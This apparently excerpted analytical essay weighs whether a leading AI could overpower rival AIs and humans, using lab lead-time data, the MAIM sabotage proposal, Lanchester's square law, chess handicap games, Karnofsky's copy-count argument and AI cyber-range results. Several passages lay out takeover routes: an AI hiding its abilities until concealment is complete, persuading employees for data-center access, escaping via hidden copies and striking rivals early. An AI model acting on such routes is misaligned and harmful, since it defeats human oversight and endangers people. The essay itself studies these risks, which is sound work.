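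Some knowledge is hard to copy because it consists of knowing how to combine many things correctly. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether AI progress would be smooth, Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said other researchers knew many of its parts, but only DeepMind knew how to put them together. That was true when DeepMind announced its results in late 2020. By the following summer, however, an academic team with far less computing power had built a program that came close. Seven months is a long time in a fast takeoff, but that team had little more than a public talk to work from.

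### How far apart the developers are now

Among public models, the leading American companies are weeks apart, judging by how quickly Anthropic won back first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking.

Researchers have better measurements of the gap between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open ones, whose weights anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months. Epoch AI later found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) made a similar comparison with Artificial Analysis scores. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

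Open models may be further behind than this suggests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, since developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. In October 2026, Epoch AI also found a gap of six to seven months in hacking, which may matter more in a conflict than the overall average.

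At METR's doubling time, a lag of four months corresponds to a ratio of about 2.2, and a lag of ten months to about 6.9. But all these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. If progress is accelerating, the follower might reach the leader's current level in less time than the lag suggests, or the same lag might mean a much larger gap in ability than it used to.

Public comparisons also leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. METR learned of three unreleased models at Anthropic, which had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. By the time customers can use a model, its developer may have been working with its successor for months. Other leading developers have unreleased models too, so the true order could differ from the public one, and the gaps could be larger or smaller than they appear.

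METR's figures are some evidence of a larger gap, but they don't establish one. When METR included models from all developers, progress was 1.4 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic alone. If a leader moved at 1.9 times the old pace and a rival at 1.4, then after a year the leader would be ahead by six months of progress at the old pace, which the rival would need a little over four months to cover. But METR said the difference might instead arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

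### Whether rivals would notice

The acceleration at Anthropic surprised even researchers who study AI progress. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models made that view much harder to defend.

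A company's publications may not reveal much about how far ahead its AI is. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document added that the true figure might plausibly be above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

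METR could say this only because Anthropic invited it in. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but it means that the facts rivals would need to judge the leader's position would also help them catch up, so the leader has two reasons to hide them.

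Inspections also take time. METR's took eleven weeks, and at the current doubling time, AI ability grows by a factor of about 1.6 over that period. If ability doubled every half month, it would grow by a factor of more than 30, and the inspectors' findings would describe a much weaker AI than the one that existed when they finished.

Rivals could look for other signs, such as orders for chips, new power lines or researchers who suddenly stop publishing. These would probably reveal a company pulling ahead by building more data centers, but would be less useful for detecting a lead that came from better software. Anthropic's speed-up, for example, didn't come from faster growth in training computation, so a rival counting its chips would have missed it.

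An AI with aims of its own might also hide what it can do. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to conceal 95% of what it was doing would behave, because it would still expect to get caught, and would act only once it could conceal everything. People would then see no small rebellions before the big one. This argument assumes that the AI can judge its own concealment very well, and a less careful AI might try too early. But if Yudkowsky is right, even the leader's own staff might not know there was anything to warn others about.

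OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. That would help when companies report honestly, at least if the reports came out every few weeks and somebody checked them.

Rivals may notice a lead and still fail to act on it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. A company that thinks a rival is pulling ahead can lobby, sue or try to hire the rival's staff, but none of these is likely to work within a month, and it can't legally break into the rival's data center to switch it off.

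### Sabotage before anyone pulls ahead

Governments have more drastic options. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using them under a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

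The argument starts from a state's fear of a rival that is about to build a superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Since both outcomes threaten the state's survival, it would rather sabotage the project first. It could corrupt a training run with a covert cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the data center. Every state knows the others would do this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

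Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already more or less in this position, because wrecking an AI project is much easier than completing one. To make the position more stable, they propose that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, put data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let others see enough of what happens inside the data centers to avoid false alarms.

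The proposal's big advantage over relying on rival AIs is that the saboteur doesn't need an equally intelligent AI. Cutting the power to a data center stops any AI running there, however intelligent. But this works only while the AI depends on buildings that the saboteur can find. Once it has copied itself to hidden locations, bombing the original data center does little to stop it.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND criticized the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. The two situations do differ in an important way. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, and everybody can recognize a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, against a country that has only trained a piece of software. If that country has nuclear weapons, the strike could start the war that deterrence was supposed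 to prevent.

The history that Hendrycks and colleagues cite isn't very encouraging either. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A government that is willing to threaten sabotage may still decide not to carry it out, and its rivals may expect this.

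It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because AI takes over research gradually, whereas a nuclear test is hard to miss. METR estimates that AI already causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic, and no government has announced that this would justify an attack. If states wait for a more dramatic sign, they may have only days left to act.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that states can't observe one another's AI progress well enough for MAIM to work, so they might miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imaginary one. Even a small error rate would be dangerous. If a state assessed its rival every month, with a 2% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years would be about 52%. More openness would help, but letting inspectors in also shows potential attackers where to aim.

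When leads are short, sabotage may simply change who is in front. If the leader is one month ahead and an attack sets it back by three, it falls two months behind the second-placed project. Everyone else then has the same reason to attack the new leader. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can hold back a takeoff only if it applies to every project that gets close, including the saboteur's own.

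The leading companies are also mostly American. If one of their AIs pulled away from the other four, the company's own government would be best placed to stop it, because it could send inspectors or get a court order instead of attacking. China could threaten sabotage, but it would have to judge whether the American government was restraining the AI or helping it.

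## How much extra intelligence it takes to beat a larger group

In the five-AI case, the leader can be better than each of its rivals and still lose to all four together. How much better it has to be to win depends mostly on whether the rivals' efforts add up. In a battle they do, so the leader needs an enormous edge to beat a united group. In hacking they may hardly add up, so a moderate edge could be enough.

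### Why numbers matter so much in a battle

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of combat. Two forces shoot at each other, and every fighter can hit any enemy. Each side then loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are. If the sides have A and B fighters, of quality a and b, then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

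As the fight goes on, aA² − bB² stays the same, where A and B are the numbers on each side and a and b are their quality. So the winner is the side with the higher value of quality times the square of its number, which is why people call this Lanchester's square law.

If each of the five AIs, with all its copies and chips, counts as a force of size 1, and each rival has a quality of 1, then the four rivals together have a strength of 1 × 4², or 16. The leader therefore needs more than 16 times the quality of any one rival to win. The number of rivals is squared because together they do four times as much damage as one would and also last four times as long, since the leader has to divide its attacks among them.

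If the leader fights the four rivals one at a time, each has a strength of only 1, and each fight reduces the leader's strength by 1. The leader then needs just over 4 times their quality to beat them all. A leader with a quality of 10 would beat all four in turn and still have 77% of its force. If it fought them together, it would lose, and the rivals would still have about 61% of their force.

| How the leader meets its rivals | Quality it needs, compared with each of them |
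|---|---|
| All four together | More than 16 times |
| Three together, then the fourth | More than 10 times |
| Two pairs, one after the other | More than 8 times |
| One at a time | More than 4 times |

A single hesitant rival therefore greatly weakens the coalition, and the leading AI has a strong reason to attack before the others have agreed on anything.

The leader's numbers are also squared. If chips stand for numbers, a leader with twice as many chips as each of its four rivals needs only 4 times their quality to beat all four at once. If it has as many chips as all four rivals combined, any advantage in quality is enough.

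At METR's rate of one doubling in time horizon every 3.6 months, a 16-fold advantage corresponds to a lead of about 14 months, and a fourfold advantage to about seven. The leading American companies' public models are only weeks apart. But time horizons don't measure strength in a fight, so this comparison is very rough.

The model is crude even for war. It fits the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 well but Kursk in 1943 poorly. In narrow places where only one fighter from each side can fight at a time, a side's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. The leader then needs 4 times its rivals' quality whether they unite or not.

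### Contests where the rivals' efforts don't add up

A hundred people together can lift more than the strongest of them, but they can't jump higher than the best jumper. Some of the ways an AI might attack its rivals are like jumping, in that success depends more on the ability of the best individual than on the combined ability of a group.

In hacking, an AI that finds a serious flaw in software used by four companies may be able to break into all four, and every extra computer is another target. The companies benefit from their numbers only if they share what they learn. If one spots the attack early, the other three may be able to fix the flaw before the attack reaches them.

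A larger group can even be at a disadvantage when the leading AI relies on persuasion. Suppose any one of fifty employees can give an AI access to a data center, and the AI has an independent 2% chance of persuading each of them. The chance that at least one agrees is about 64%. If the company's rules instead require two particular employees to agree, the chance drops to 0.04%, however many people the company employs.

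Whether a larger group has an advantage in invention depends on the discovery. If only the leader is capable of making it, four weaker AIs won't get there by working side by side. But many discoveries come from trying a lot of things. If each of the four has a 20% chance of finding a defense in time, and they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. If they all think alike, as AIs with similar training might, that chance stays close to 20%.

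### Chess champions against the world

Contests between one strong player and a large, organized group are rare, but chess has had several. On 21 June 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to play. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined. Each side had about a day for each move, and Kasparov's opponents, called the World, played whichever move got the most votes. Four talented young players recommended moves, and voters argued about them on a discussion board.

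Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Some of the World's trouble came from poor organization. Its discussion board was public, so Kasparov could read its plans. Near the end, a delay kept voters from seeing the move recommended by Irina Krush, the adviser whose analysis had helped the team most, and they chose a weaker one.

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, did slightly worse in 2025. More than 143,000 people played against him on Chess.com, again with a day for each move and a vote on the World's reply. They played freestyle chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start on shuffled squares, so memorized openings are little help. Chess.com expected Carlsen to win easily, but after six weeks the World forced a draw on move 32. The rules banned help from chess programs, though nobody could check whether all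 the voters complied. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand won a similar game against nearly 70,000 people in 2024.

The champions won two games and drew one, which is a tiny sample, but it suggests that having more players doesn't help much in chess. Most of the voters were far weaker than the champions, and another 50,000 of them would probably have changed nothing. The World did well when its best analysts found good moves and the other voters followed them. A coalition of AIs could do this much better than a crowd of strangers, since its members could check one another's analysis in seconds and wouldn't have to publish it.

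The champions were also only slightly stronger than the best people advising or voting against them. Testing a huge advantage requires a machine as the stronger player.

### Engines that start without a knight

In 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the chess program Komodo, which started each game without one of its knights. Komodo was probably about a thousand rating points stronger. On the Elo scale, a player that far behind should score about 0.3% of the points in normal games, or one draw in roughly 160 games. With the extra knight, Smerdon won the match 5–1.

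Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full set is worth 39 points, not counting the king. Smerdon therefore had 39 points against 36, an advantage of about 8%, and this outweighed an enormous difference in skill. The percentage advantage also grows as the players exchange pieces. If each side loses 30 points, the score is 9 against 6, an advantage of 50%.

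Yet the amount of material that makes up for weaker play isn't fixed. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, another program, have trained versions of it to play with pieces missing. These versions set traps and keep the position complicated, whereas earlier programs tended to assume that their opponent would find the best reply. They have beaten grandmasters in fast games while missing a knight, and many strong amateurs while missing a queen. Human opponents do better with more time to think. A leading AI might likewise learn to exploit its rivals' particular mistakes, and it would gain most in a conflict that moved too fast for them to check their plans.

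All these games have fixed rules. Both players see the whole board, and neither can buy another rook, bribe the opponent's advisers or attack before the game starts. A much more intelligent AI might gain most from actions nobody had thought to rule out, so its advantage could be much larger than chess results suggest. But the rules also protect the stronger player. Smerdon couldn't switch off Komodo's computer when he was losing, whereas the people opposing an AI might be able to cut its power.

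### One human among chimpanzees

Barnett has argued that the first AI slightly smarter than people couldn't take over the world alone, for much the same reason that one human in the wild couldn't take over a band of chimpanzees. The human is far more intelligent, but the chimpanzees are strong and numerous. Like Grace, Barnett thinks people owe most of their power to shared knowledge and cooperation.

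One reply is that an AI, unlike a human alone in the forest, starts out with most of that knowledge. A human with a rifle and plenty of ammunition would have a much better chance against the chimpanzees. In Lanchester's terms, the rifle greatly raises her quality as a fighter.

But a metallurgist who knew how rifles work and was dropped into the forest with nothing would still need ore, a furnace and a lot of time to make one, and the chimpanzees could attack her long before she finished. An AI is better placed because it can buy things and hire people. It still needs time to turn what it knows into factories or weapons, and others can interfere during that time.

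Barnett instead took the role of culture to mean that the first human-level AIs should have a smaller advantage over people than humans had over other animals. Language gave humans a huge advantage because other animals hardly share knowledge at all, but these AIs will join a world that already shares knowledge very well.

Kokotajlo answered that AIs might have some new advantage as important as language was. For example, many copies of an AI could learn directly from one another's experience. Another participant in the same discussion imagined a single AI doctor for all of Britain, which would gain about three centuries of experience with patients every day. No human doctor could learn even a small part of that from colleagues.

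A skeptic pointed out that developers don't normally build AIs that can share what they have learned in this way, and that doing so would probably take real effort. The skeptic also noted that if AIs got much of their power from working together, they could become powerful as a group while each was still a fairly limited thinker. An individual AI would then be less likely to invent a plan that nobody else could understand.

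This kind of learning would also affect an AI's lead over its rivals. If AIs improve with every job their copies do, the one whose company has the most customers will learn fastest. Rival AIs could read the same books, but they couldn't get the same experience unless their companies took some of those customers.

### Winning by numbers alone

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, if enough of them worked together.

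His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He used an estimate that training the first human-level AI, perhaps around 2036, would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and that each copy would need about 10¹⁴ a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power that trained the AI could run

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁸

copies for a year. That is about 300 million skilled workers, more than a thousand times as many as Google or Intel employed. They could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on the chips they had. Karnofsky thought they could also recruit human allies and set up somewhere safe from shutdown, then build weapons or take over other people's computers.

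The number of copies depends heavily on the available computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. By the same arithmetic, that much computation would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. This is roughly the size of Google's workforce, though the copies could work day and night. If Cannell was right about the world's high-end AI chips in 2023, together they could have run about 12 million copies. Companies have added many chips since then, but running 300 million copies would still take an enormous amount of hardware.

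Three hundred million copies would also be hard to hide. If a high-end chip does 10¹⁵ calculations a second and uses about a kilowatt, they would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, which is about Britain's average electricity use. Somebody would notice even if the chips were ten times as efficient. But 100,000 copies would need only 10,000 chips and 10 megawatts, which one ordinary data center could provide. An AI could therefore escape with far fewer copies than it would need to defeat everyone.

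Managing so many workers is another problem. According to one reply to Karnofsky, a commodity trading firm given a million new employees would struggle to find useful work for them. A million drones watching a city might be easy enough to direct, but even a thousand office workers need a careful division of labor. More capable AIs could perhaps supervise the others, and companies might have years to learn how to organize them.

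Rivals change the argument more than any of this. If five companies each run 300 million copies, there are 1.5 billion AIs. If all of them side against humans, Karnofsky's case becomes stronger. If only the leader's copies turn against humans, they face 1.2 billion AIs of about the same ability, as well as the humans. By the square law, the leader would again need more than 16 times its rivals' quality, and AIs that are no better than people don't have that advantage.

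Karnofsky considered the idea that many companies with AIs would balance one another. He thought this wouldn't help if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate against them, because the outcome would depend on the total strength of AIs compared with humans. So his argument from numbers applies mainly when the rivals join the leader, and it doesn't show how one AI could defeat the others.

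The same reply to Karnofsky suggests that a country in second place might skip safety work to catch up. It could then end up with hundreds of millions of AI copies that were no more loyal than the leader's.

### Breaking into a network that nobody is defending

Computer security offers direct evidence of what a better AI can do to an opponent. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the part of the network they were targeting in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had built the network with strong security and without deliberately adding a way in.

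Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with one further run cut short by a technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Only eight months earlier, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a much easier network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

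Ability seems to work more like a threshold in this test than in Lanchester's model, since one generation of models always failed and the next always succeeded. But the test doesn't show whether many copies of the weaker model could have succeeded where one failed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 5% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, but a hundred would almost certainly include a success.

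The conditions also favored the attacker. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The network was small. Its machines had automated protection, but no human or AI was there to respond to the attack, according to Help Net Security. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results weren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

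An attacker that needs 15 hours gives defenders a lot of time to notice it. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI attackers left warning signs when they faced defenses, and that their results varied widely from run to run. But it tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, and the variation, at least, has since disappeared on AISI's network.

### When AIs defend the network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested the same attacks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model than either Astra. In one-hour sessions with no defender, it captured all 6 targets on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one.

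Defending every machine mattered much more than the number of defenders. Defending a single machine barely helped on the larger network, where the attacker still captured 18 to 21 targets, because it could get in through other machines just like the defended one. When AIs defended every machine, the attacker captured nothing on either network. One defender controlling all 30 machines did as well as 30 defenders with one machine each. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the single defender cost $1.31, compared with $63 for the 30 defenders.

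But the defenders made every server on the larger network unreachable, which would have stopped a real company from working. In an earlier experiment, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches in which two teams of AIs each attacked the other's machine and defended their own. Teams fixed at least one flaw 54% of the time and broke into the opposing machine 28% of the time. When a defense counted only if the team also kept everything running, the defenders' success rate fell to 24%, and the difference between attack and defense was too small to distinguish from chance. With so few matches, one side could still have had a moderate advantage.

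Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two networks that were more realistic. The defender had administrator access and a 30-minute head start. On one network, the attacker gained nothing in almost seven hours. On the other, the attacker still won, but needed about 12 hours instead of 4 and seized control of 6 machines instead of 11. These were single runs, so luck may have played a large part, but they suggest that an AI of equal ability can slow an attacker down even when it can't stop it. That could give other members of a coalition time to respond.

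The test that came closest to pitting a group of weaker AIs against a stronger one replaced the defender with a much smaller model. This model had captured nothing when it attacked the simpler networks, but it defended them just as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did. It also kept the attacker out of one of the realistic networks, though mostly because that network already had good security.

On the other realistic network, the smaller model ran 66 agents at once and noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But the agents' numbers and early detection didn't make up for their poor judgment about what to protect. They spent most of their effort on the wrong things, and after four hours one of them accidentally locked the whole team out. The attacker took control of 11 machines, as many as it had with no defender. The researchers hadn't adapted their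 instructions to the smaller model, so better preparation might have helped.
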